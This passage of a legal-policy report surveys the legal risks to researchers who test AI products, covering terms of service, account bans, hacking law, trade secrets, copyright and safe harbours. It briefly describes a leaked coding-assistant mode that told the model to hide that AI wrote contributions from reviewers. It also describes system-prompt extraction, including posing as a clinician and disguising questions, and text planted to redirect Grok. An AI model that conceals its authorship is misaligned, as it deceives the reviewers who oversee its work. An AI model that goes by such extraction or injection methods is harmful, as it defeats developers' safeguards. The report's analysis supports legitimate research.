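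The limits on automation may cause researchers more trouble. An auditor who wants to ask an assistant the same question a thousand times will normally use software, but Anthropic forbids automated use of its consumer apps, though it allows it through the API. Anthropic's published system prompts don't apply to the API, and the filter that stopped ChatGPT writing certain names didn't operate in OpenAI's API. A researcher who uses the API to comply with the terms may therefore test a product without the layer they wanted to study.

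Google and SpaceXSI make exceptions for testing they have approved. SpaceXSI's exception has become more formal. In January 2025 xAI asked only for its "official blessing", but SpaceXSI now asks for written consent. Companies have a reason to insist on approval, because a criminal and a professor may send the same message. But requiring approval also lets a company exclude the testers most likely to embarrass it.

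Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* cover Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on phones, and forbid developers from extracting any part of it, including its "parameter weights".

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI all limit their bans on reverse engineering to what the law allows. This limit has a practical effect in the European Union, where the Software Directive grants a right to study programs. American law helps researchers less. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a software licence that banned reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have allowed it.

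One of Anthropic's clauses prohibits conduct, regardless of technique, that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Read literally, this could cover an accurate finding that makes Anthropic look bad. Anthropic did not treat Weiss's extraction of the soul document that way in 2025, but a researcher with a less flattering discovery might reasonably want more assurance than that precedent offers.

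### Account bans

The most likely penalty is losing the account. OpenAI can suspend anyone it decides has broken its terms, or whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI". Google promises a warning, a reason and a chance to fix the problem, except in cases such as when a warning would compromise an investigation. It can also delete a person's whole Google Account, so someone who broke the rules while testing Gemini could lose their email too. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, let the company close an account without notice and bar anyone it has previously removed. All three companies accept appeals, but their terms set no deadline for a decision.

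X's terms cover Grok's public account on X. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, said these terms "will stifle independent research". The terms set damages of $15,000 per million posts for people who access more than a million posts in a day without permission. A study of Grok's replies could stay well below a million posts a day.

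In September 2024, OpenAI emailed some users who had tried to see the hidden reasoning of its new model, o1, telling them to stop or risk losing access to it. The model reasoned at length before answering, but ChatGPT showed users only a summary of that reasoning. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, managed a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI. Other users, including the prompt engineer Riley Goodside, reported that just using the phrase "reasoning trace" could trigger a warning. OpenAI had said that it hid the reasoning partly for competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor what the model was thinking. Both reasons are understandable, but a system that reacts to a two-word phrase will also flag people who are only curious.

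Midjourney banned Reid Southen over his copyright findings and kept his subscription fee, then banned him again when he carried on from a second account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites his case as evidence that companies have suspended researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so its description of his case is partly his own.

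In August 2025, Anthropic cut off its rival OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still let OpenAI use the model for benchmarking and safety tests. A graduate student who broke the same terms could not count on being offered the same exception.

These cases don't show how often companies ban researchers. A company may not know that a suspended user was doing research, and a researcher who needs the account back has a reason to keep quiet.

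A ban can also end work unrelated to the offence, because many AI researchers use the same few models for everything. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who wait for someone else to try a method first, choose milder subjects, or share their results only with close contacts. This account comes from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. It is good evidence that researchers fear bans, but it does not measure how much research that fear has prevented.

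### Contract claims

A company can sue a researcher for breach of contract, but to recover much money it has to show that the breach caused a loss. This is difficult when the damage came from publishing something true. X faced this problem when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts for reports on hate speech, and sought compensation for advertisers who had left. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. The ruling is encouraging for researchers, but the group still had to pay lawyers to defend it.

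A researcher may worry more about a court order to stop than about damages. OpenAI's terms require arbitration, a private alternative to court, for most disputes, but either side can go straight to a judge for an injunction against "unauthorized use or abuse". SpaceXSI requires most American users to bring or defend cases in one of two Texas counties, which could be expensive for someone who lives elsewhere.

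Some terms also include an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses and legal fees. Anthropic and SpaceXSI ask individuals for one, and Anthropic's applies even to an "alleged breach". Courts often read indemnities as covering claims by outsiders, not the company's own claims against the user. OpenAI and Google ask only businesses and organisations for one. These could include universities, whose lawyers may therefore be more cautious than their researchers.

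### Access "without authorization"

A breach of contract is not normally a crime, but for years American prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms could be one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. The Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person acted for financial gain. A company can also sue under the Act, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

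The Act doesn't define "authorization". If authorization depends on a company's terms, the company can decide which access is criminal, and can change that whenever it updates the terms. If it depends only on technical barriers, a researcher who breaks the terms without bypassing a barrier has committed no offence under the Act. Three cases have moved the law most of the way towards the second reading.

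*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the case closest to AI research. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited, and sued the government because they feared prosecution. The judge held that breaking the terms of public websites in this way would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, then dismissed the case because nothing was left to decide. His reasoning also fits a researcher who tests a chatbot with invented customers, but other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling.

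The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) binds lower courts. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a number plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled by six votes to three that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because a person exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, whatever their motive. The majority described this as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" and warned that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of ordinary people.

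A subscriber who questions ChatGPT to expose its faults is therefore in a strong position. OpenAI has given them access, and a motive OpenAI dislikes doesn't make that access unauthorized. But in a footnote, the Supreme Court declined to say whether limits on access have to be technical or can also be set by contract, so a company could still argue that its terms put the system prompt off limits. That argument looks weak when the terms never mention the prompt and the product outputs it in reply to a question, but no Supreme Court ruling excludes it.

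The data company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and carried on after LinkedIn told it to stop. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the appeals court for California and other western states said that access "without authorization" probably doesn't cover pages open to everyone. The ruling was preliminary, so it didn't settle the point. The ruling should protect someone who reads the code that a public website sends to every visitor, as the researchers who studied Persona's test site said they had done.

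hiQ still lost in the end. In November 2022 a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the next month it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on collecting the data. A researcher can win the argument about hacking and still lose on the contract.

In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues point out that OpenAI accused The New York Times of hacking because the newspaper had tested its models before suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI made the accusation in its defense and did not sue the newspaper under the Act, but a researcher with less money than the Times might take it as a threat.

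### False credentials

The case law helps researchers least when they lie to gain access. A false name is the mildest such lie. If a service gives an account to anyone with an email address, the researcher could have got one without the false name, and *Sandvig* supports the researcher. The terms of service may still prohibit false names. Google's, for example, forbid users to hide their identity in order to break its other rules.

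Returning after a ban carries more legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same western appeals court ruled that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook members' accounts after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The members had given permission, but Facebook had withdrawn its own. The court said that breaking the terms of service would not by itself have made the access unauthorised. It later treated *hiQ* differently because the Facebook data in *Power Ventures* was behind a login.

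It is hard to say which of these rulings would fit Southen's second Midjourney account. He signed up openly for a service that was still accepting customers, but the company had already removed him. The Register of Copyrights' view that a new account isn't circumvention doesn't settle the question under the hacking law, where the answer depends on the person's permission as well as the barrier. Researchers most need a lawyer when they receive a written order to stop that is addressed to them by name.

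Using someone else's credentials is riskier still. If a service admits only doctors and checks their registration numbers, a researcher who enters a real doctor's number bypasses a check meant to keep them out. In its lawsuits over prompt extraction, OpenEvidence has accused rivals of posing as doctors. The same reasoning would apply to a borrowed password. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man whose associates had used a current employee's login after his former employer withdrew their access.

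In its settlement with LinkedIn, hiQ agreed that LinkedIn could establish liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because hiQ had paid contractors who used fake accounts to view pages behind LinkedIn's login. The settlement binds only the two companies and sets no precedent, but it suggests that lawyers on both sides thought using fake accounts was much harder to defend than reading public pages.

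### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues quote the department's definition, which covers people who access a computer only to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw. Researchers must also try to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety.

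That definition fits Rehberger's discovery that an attacker could plant text to make Grok answer one person differently. Satheesan's study of Proctorio is a poor fit, because a detector that misses Black faces is unfair but not necessarily insecure. To address this, Longpre and colleagues extend the definition in their own proposal to any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally disallows. The department has not adopted their version.

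Another part of the policy may be more useful to people who test for bias, because it doesn't depend on finding a security flaw. Under the policy, prosecutors should not bring a case merely because someone broke a website's terms. The examples include creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, much as Wilson and Mislove had planned. But the policy allows charges when a company has clearly withdrawn permission in writing and the person has understood this, so it offers little protection to someone who ignores a personal ban.

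The policy is also only an instruction to federal prosecutors. The department can change it without asking Congress, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' hacking laws, or private companies. Most researchers are more likely to face action from an AI company than from the government, and the company can sue under the same Act even if prosecutors decline to bring charges.

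### The United Kingdom

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also apply in the UK, ban reverse engineering, automated extraction and bypassing safeguards in nearly the same words as the American version. UK copyright law has kept the European right to study a program, which a contract cannot override.

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by trying to access a program or data that they know they have no authority to access, even if they cause no damage and don't want money. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act has no defence for research in the public interest.

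British law gives more weight to permission than the American cases do. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that an American Express employee's access to customer accounts not assigned to her was unauthorised, although no technical barrier had stopped her. A British researcher therefore can't rely on the absence of such a barrier. They could argue that the company allowed them to question its chatbot and that they didn't know they weren't authorised to obtain the answer. That defence would be reasonable for a customer who simply asked for the prompt, but poor if the company had already written to tell them to stop.

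Security companies and researchers have campaigned since 2020, under the name CyberUp, for a defence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act. In January 2025, ministers rejected an attempt in the House of Lords to add one to a data bill. But that December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they met certain safeguards.

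Such a defence would have the same gap as the American policy. It would suit someone who found that a shop's assistant could be tricked into revealing other customers' addresses. But if they found that the shop had told the assistant to hide the £25 kettle, they would have trouble calling that a vulnerability, because the assistant was working as the shop intended.

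## Trade-secret and copyright claims

An AI company can also accuse a researcher of taking its property. A system prompt, a blocklist or a file of model weights may be a trade secret, a copyrighted work or both. Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company keeps to itself, while copyright protects the way someone has expressed information.

### What makes a prompt a trade secret

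The main American trade-secret law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), and nearly every state has a similar one. Under the DTSA, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. It must also have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

The owner then has to prove misappropriation. A person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it when they know, or have reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it. Someone who used improper means also misappropriates the secret by disclosing or using it without consent. The Act lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, spying and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means, and expressly excludes reverse engineering. A company that buys a rival's engine and takes it apart therefore does not violate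 the DTSA, even if it learns the secret.

A kettle shop's instruction to hide its £25 model would make a poor trade secret, because other shops already know how to push expensive stock and would learn little from it. Customers would gain most from reading it, since they could save £35, and the shop would be reluctant to tell a judge that the secret was valuable because it misled customers. A long prompt that makes a medical assistant more accurate is a much better candidate, because a competitor could use it.

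### OpenEvidence's suits against three competitors

OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company whose chatbot answers doctors' clinical questions, filed three lawsuits in 2025 over this kind of prompt. It sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian company, in February, then Doximity and Veracity Health in June. All three defendants were competitors, and none was doing research for the public.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered using the official identification number of a medical professional in Florida. In November 2024 he allegedly sent the chatbot dozens of messages meant to make it reveal its system prompt, some disguised as medical questions. OpenEvidence sent Pathway a letter that December demanding that it stop, and alleged that Pathway used the service once more afterward.

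Pathway asked the court to dismiss all five claims in Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

| Claim | OpenEvidence's allegation | Pathway's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Pathway used a false identity and disguised questions to get the prompt, then improved its own product with it | OpenEvidence had identified no secret and shown nothing taken |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The false identifier made the access unauthorised, and dealing with it cost over $5,000 | The website was open to the public, and the cost of blocking a rival's accounts doesn't count |
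| Breach of contract | Pathway broke terms against impersonation and bypassing protective measures | Visitors never had to accept the terms, and no harm followed |
| Section 1201 | Pathway got round identity checks, passwords and the model's built-in refusals | Using an ordinary account and asking questions is not circumvention |
| Massachusetts unfair-competition law | Pathway took secrets held in Massachusetts and pursued customers there | Pathway had not acted mainly in Massachusetts |

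Some of Pathway's arguments were weaker than others. It said Mullie could have asked the same questions without an account, but the public version allowed only two a week, so asking two dozen would have taken three months. Its contract argument was about unregistered visitors, but Mullie had registered.

Pathway Medical's answer on trade secrets was stronger, because OpenEvidence never told the court what its prompt contained, even in a confidential filing. Pathway objected that OpenEvidence had offered metaphors instead, such as "blueprint" and "brain". A judge would need more than that to decide whether the prompt differed from those already public, including the ones Anthropic publishes. OpenEvidence had, however, protected its prompt more carefully than many companies do. Only the few employees who worked on the prompt could see it, staff signed confidentiality agreements, and developers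 had trained the model to resist extraction.

The value of the prompt was also in doubt. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann described OpenEvidence's prompt as "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model". But as far as anyone knows, he had not read it either, and a few well-chosen instructions can be quite valuable, as ChatGPT's study mode shows.

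OpenEvidence had still less evidence that Pathway got the prompt. It quoted Mullie's questions but not the chatbot's replies, and alleged success only "on information and belief", which lawyers write when their client suspects something but can't yet prove it. Pathway said the chatbot had replied, in varying words, that the question was outside the service's scope. OpenEvidence ran the chatbot and presumably had the full conversation, so its failure to quote the replies counts against it, although it also suspected Pathway of using accounts that OpenEvidence had not found. Pathway argued that a failed attempt is not misappropriation. That argument would probably defeat a claim for damages, but OpenEvidence also alleged "threatened" misappropriation, which a court can issue an order to prevent.

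OpenEvidence asked for triple damages and the destruction of any Pathway product that contained its secrets. It also asked to inspect Pathway's internal messages and every version of its source code. Pathway complained that these demands rested on a single 15-minute chat. Independent researchers have no competing product to destroy, but a demand for internal messages could be serious for a journalist who has promised to protect a source.

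### How the cases ended

Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors, announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway on 23 October but kept the right to sue again, and it planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Eight days later, OpenEvidence told a federal court in California that it had settled with Veracity, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported.

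The Doximity suit lasted longer and became more bitter. OpenEvidence again accused a competitor of posing as a medical professional to extract its prompt. In September 2025, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case, saying OpenEvidence was using the courts to "stifle fair competition". Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* records that two rivals accused OpenEvidence of "deceit, harassment and defamation" that November. Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, that the two companies had settled.

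As a result, no jury decided whether the prompt was a trade secret, or whether questioning a chatbot is an improper way to get one. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers, says the Pathway case left these issues "unanswered for now".

Another dispute between competitors suggests that courts will want evidence of specific misconduct. xAI sued OpenAI after eight of its employees moved there around the same time. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reported that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for a second time in June 2026, because asking a recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. That case was about hiring, not extraction, but OpenEvidence relied on a similar suspicion when it pointed to how quickly Pathway's product had grown.

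### When studying a product becomes improper

In its motion, Pathway compared Mullie's account to benchmarking, in which companies test each other's products, and otherwise argued that it had taken nothing. It did not defend its conduct as lawful reverse engineering, though Perko describes the motion that way in *Defending the Algorithm*, a law-firm article drafted with help from GPT-5.

A reverse-engineering defence would have been reasonable, though. Grimmelmann called getting a model to reveal its prompt "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering". OpenEvidence had tried to pre-empt this defence by comparing benchmarking to buying and tasting a competitor's soda, and prompt extraction to sneaking into the competitor's building for the recipe. The analogy leaves out buying the soda and analysing it to work out the recipe, which is ordinary reverse engineering. Questioning a chatbot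 as a customer, in its own chat window, seems closer to this than to breaking in.

A false identity makes this defence much harder, because the DTSA lists misrepresentation as an improper means. If Mullie used a Florida clinician's number to get unlimited access, OpenEvidence could argue that he obtained everything he learned improperly, even if his questions were innocent. Pathway replied that he was a licensed Canadian doctor with no American number and had registered under his own name. It also said that OpenEvidence's head of engineering, who was not a doctor, had posed as one to use Pathway's service. Even if true, this would show only that both companies had used false identities. A researcher can avoid the problem by using the access that ordinary customers get.

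Courts have occasionally found that a lawful way of obtaining a trade secret was still improper. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court ruled against two photographers who had flown over an unfinished chemical plant and photographed it for an unknown client. They had not trespassed, but the court thought DuPont should not have to put a roof over a building site to keep its process secret. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg Law that anyone can now see such a site on Google Earth. He expected a similar "arms race" over AI, in which a court will eventually decide that a developer did enough to protect a prompt even though someone clever extracted it.

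*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is a more immediate worry for people who send automated questions. Compulife let anyone request life-insurance quotes from its website, and a competitor used software to collect millions of them. The appeals court held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because nobody could have gathered so many by hand. A researcher who asks a chatbot 10,000 questions to infer a hidden rule is also collecting more than a person could by hand. But Compulife's competitor had copied much of a valuable database, whereas a researcher's published error rate is not a substitute for the product.

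A contract that bans reverse engineering has a less certain effect. The DTSA treats breaking a duty of secrecy as improper, but a promise not to take a product apart is not quite a promise to keep its contents secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge in California declined to treat reverse engineering as improper merely because a licence prohibited it. Other courts may give such a clause more weight, and the company can still sue for breach of contract. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, doubted that a company could create a trade secret by putting "no reverse engineering" on a public AI product whose prompt is easy to obtain.

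### Whether a chatbot can give away its own secret

Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether details can still be a trade secret if a model freely provides them. That probably depends on how easily people can get them. If a shop's chatbot recites its prompt to any visitor who asks, the text is readily ascertainable and the shop has taken no reasonable measures to keep it secret. The shop would have a better case if it had limited access to registered customers, trained the model to refuse such requests and closed the accounts of people who kept trying to extract the prompt.

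Those measures only have to be reasonable, so a developer might argue that one successful extraction doesn't prove carelessness. But the review by Neumann and colleagues showed that such measures usually fail, so a company that puts a valuable secret into a public chatbot's prompt is taking a known risk. It could often keep the most valuable material in ordinary software on its servers, where questions to the model can't reach it.

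Encrypted models on phones are easier to defend as trade secrets, because the developer has protected the file and its contents don't appear in the product's answers. However, reverse engineering a phone one owns is still a proper means of learning a secret under the DTSA, and the legal risk then comes mainly from section 1201.

Once a prompt has circulated widely, people who later read or discuss it are hardly revealing a secret, but the person who first released it may still be liable if they used improper means. Being a researcher rather than a competitor helps less than it seems to, because publishing a prompt ends its secrecy altogether, whereas a competitor that copies it privately leaves it secret from everyone else. The researcher makes no profit for a court to take away, and a jury may sympathise, but neither is a defence under the DTSA.

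### Copyright in a prompt, and fair use

Copyright protects original writing from the moment someone records it, so a company doesn't have to keep a prompt secret to own the copyright. It protects the wording but not the ideas or methods described. Anyone may build an assistant that asks for confirmation before a purchase, even if they learned the rule from OpenAI's prompt. A plain instruction such as "do not mention cheaper stock" is probably not creative enough to qualify for copyright, but the much longer soul document that Weiss extracted from Claude clearly qualifies.

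Fair use is the American rule that lets people use copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, reporting and research. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the person took, and the effect on the work's market. A researcher who quotes two sentences of a long prompt to show that a shop misleads its customers has a strong case on nearly all of these factors. The shop may lose sales because readers dislike what it did, but the researcher's article doesn't serve as a substitute for the prompt. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court said that copyright law doesn't count lost demand caused by criticism as market harm.

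Posting a complete prompt is riskier, because a competitor could install it in another product. The prompt is also unpublished, which counts against the researcher. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. But the magazine had taken the most newsworthy passages just before an authorised extract was due, and few companies plan to sell their prompts to readers. A researcher could also argue that nobody can check a disputed sentence without its context. That would justify giving the full text to someone verifying the finding, and perhaps publishing it if the company denies everything.

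Fair use can also protect copying done during a study. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade copied Sega's programs to work out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The appeals court allowed this because copying was the only way to reach the parts that copyright didn't protect. A researcher who copies an app's code to learn what it calculates from a photograph could make a similar argument.

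A company must also register the copyright in a prompt written in the United States before it can sue for infringement. It can usually claim statutory damages and legal fees only if it registered before the infringement began. Most developers don't register their prompts because they rewrite them so often.

### Takedown notices

Copyright owners can get material removed from websites without going to court. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website avoids liability for what its users post if it promptly removes anything that a copyright owner reports in a proper notice. The owner has to identify the work and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. Most websites comply because they risk being held liable for a user's post if they ignore the notice.

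The user can send a counter-notice. The website must restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues, but by then a news story may be over. The counter-notice also has to include the user's name and address, which will put off a researcher who works under a pseudonym. In *Lenz v. Universal*, an appeals court held that owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. A user can sue over a false notice, but has to show that the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts, and few people succeed.

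Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, went through this process in 2020. He had examined Proctorio's exam software and posted tweets criticising it, with links to short excerpts of its code. Proctorio sent Twitter a copyright notice, and Twitter removed three of the tweets, which hid accurate quotations from the software during an argument about what it did. Twitter later restored the tweets. Johnson sued Proctorio in April 2021 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, arguing that he had made fair use of the code. Proctorio countersued, including for copyright infringement. They settled in March 2022 and dropped their claims against each other, so no court ruled on the excerpts.

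Ian Linkletter, who worked on teaching technology at the University of British Columbia, had a worse experience in Canada. In 2020 he tweeted links to Proctorio's training videos for instructors, which were unlisted on YouTube but visible to anyone with the link. Proctorio sued him for breach of confidence and copyright infringement, and quickly obtained a court order against sharing the material. Linkletter asked the court to dismiss the case under a provincial law that protects public debate. A judge narrowed the order in 2022 but let the case continue, and an appeal court agreed in April 2023. By then Linkletter had spent more than two and a half years defending himself, and the courts had not yet tried the claims.

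### The source code of Claude Code

Anthropic has twice sent takedown notices over Claude Code, its coding assistant, which runs partly on the user's computer. In early 2025 a developer reconstructed readable source code from the version that customers download and posted it on GitHub. GitHub removed the code after Anthropic sent a notice.

Anthropic made the second release by mistake on 31 March 2026, when it published an update containing a file from which anyone could rebuild the program's source code, about half a million lines. The company blamed human error in packaging. Thousands of people copied the code, and after a notice from Anthropic, GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories (project folders). Many of these held only copies of material that Anthropic had deliberately made public. Anthropic said this affected more repositories than intended, and withdrew the notice for all but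 one repository and 96 copies of it.

Developers who read the code found features that users had reason to care about. One, called "undercover mode", applied when Anthropic's staff used Claude Code on public software projects, and told the model to leave out internal information and any sign that an AI had written the contribution. A company may reasonably keep the names of unreleased models private, but hiding the use of AI from volunteers who review the code is harder to defend, especially as some projects have rules about AI use. Another feature added fake tools to the model's data to mislead competitors who tried to copy its behaviour.

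Copyright prevented others from distributing Anthropic's code, but anyone could still describe what the code did, and programmers soon began writing their own versions in other languages. Anthropic's rights may also be narrower than its notices implied. American copyright requires a human author, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said a few months earlier that Claude was writing all of his contributions to the product. A short quotation from the "undercover" instructions would have been enough for accountability, and much easier to defend as fair use than half a million lines of code.

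### Trade secrets and wrongdoing in Europe

The European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret much as American law does, but gives a fuller description of the right to study a product. People may lawfully acquire a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public. They may do the same with a product lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty restricts them from acquiring the secret.

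The EU Trade Secrets Directive leaves more room for contracts than the Software Directive does. Its preamble accepts reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product "except when otherwise contractually agreed". Even if copyright law allows a European researcher to run the tests, a company may therefore still argue that the contract barred the researcher from acquiring a secret. That argument looks weaker for a chatbot open to everyone, because the directive's requirement that the researcher have no legal duty to limit acquisition of the secret applies most clearly to products in someone's possession.

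The larger difference is that the directive can protect people who publish a secret. It requires national courts to reject a claim against someone who, to protect the general public interest, revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity". It also protects free expression, including journalism. The DTSA gives immunity to people who report a suspected crime or other violation of law, but only if they do so in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, or in a sealed court filing. An American could use that immunity after sending the kettle instruction to a consumer-protection agency, but not after posting it online.

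A European who posted the same instruction could argue that the shop was misleading its customers, which EU consumer law prohibits. The defence would be less certain for a finding that is troubling but lawful, such as a chatbot's instruction to sound human or a face detector that works badly for some students. A national court would decide whether that counts as "misconduct" or "wrongdoing", and the researcher would have to publish before knowing the answer.

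## Safe harbours that exist or have been proposed

A legal safe harbour is a company's advance promise not to sue researchers. It usually covers people who test a product in good faith, report what they find and avoid harming anyone. Some proposals add a technical safe harbour, under which the company also agrees not to suspend the researcher's account, or at least to hear an appeal if it does.

A safe harbour's wording affects how much protection a researcher gets. If a company only promises not to sue, a prosecutor can still argue that the researcher had no permission. Declaring the research authorised gives stronger protection, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 both depend on permission. But a company can't give up someone else's rights. If an AI company promised not to sue researchers who studied its model, a business that rents the model could still sue over a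 prompt it had written. A company also can't authorise crimes such as possessing child sexual abuse images, which an image generator may produce during testing.

### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer both kinds of safe harbour. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with the most at Midjourney. They withheld the details of most cases to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders can't check them. They also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join the company's research programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may fear losing the chance of a job at the company they test, a fear that neither kind of safe harbour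 would remove.

A comparison of seven companies' policies found that only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible way to appeal against a penalty, and only Google and Inflection gave users much explanation when they blocked a request. Where safe harbours existed, they mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as a way into another person's account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so a researcher whose findings embarrassed either company would depend on that company to judge them fairly.

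Under the legal promise that Longpre and colleagues drafted, the company would make no section 1201 claim, treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any of its terms that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

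The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company's automated monitoring can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who sends the same messages. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their names, institutions, topics and timetable in advance. When the monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if there was none. If there was one, they would check that the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, had kept to the registered topics and had followed the disclosure rules. If the company still suspended the account, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would decide within about 30 days. Alternatively, universities and non-profit organisations could approve researchers themselves and take responsibility for any misuse.

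Registration would work well for a university laboratory, but it would have done little for greentheonly, who studied Tesla's software under a pseudonym, or for the developer who published a working copy of Apple's NeuralHash. Researchers who register also reveal to the company what they are looking for. This hardly matters in a study of whether a model gives dangerous advice, but a company could delete an embarrassing sentence from its system prompt before the study began.

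The open letter that the copyright applicants later cited supported this proposal and had more than 350 signatures. ARVA, a group that studies AI flaws and whose member helped write the letter, summarised the letter's demand as "basic protections and more equitable access" for good-faith research. OpenAI had already responded to a draft of the paper by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but found its scope ambiguous. A hobbyist, for example, might wonder whether their work counted as academic. Cohere, another of the seven companies, allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise. Nearly a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

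### Where researchers can report a flaw

Most safe harbours require researchers to report their findings to the company, which can be difficult. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about the existing channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, including Anthropic's but not OpenAI's or Google's. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. A researcher whose finding affected several companies usually had to fill in a separate form for each, and the team found little evidence that developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

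FLARE-AI is also the name of the free tool they built to fix this. The researcher completes one form, with only six required fields, and can send the report to several organisations or download it. The tool accepts reports of any kind of flaw, an approach influenced by an earlier paper from some of the same researchers, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The form makes reporting easier, but it neither obliges the recipient to fix anything nor protects the sender from a lawsuit. The FLARE-AI paper calls safe harbours "essential".

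Many companies have no suitable channel for reports about AI. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of the companies it studied did not mention AI in their disclosure policies. Another 39% either rejected reports about AI or had no way to receive reports. The companies that did address AI tended to focus on technical flaws, whereas most real incidents involved harmful content.

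### HackerOne's framework

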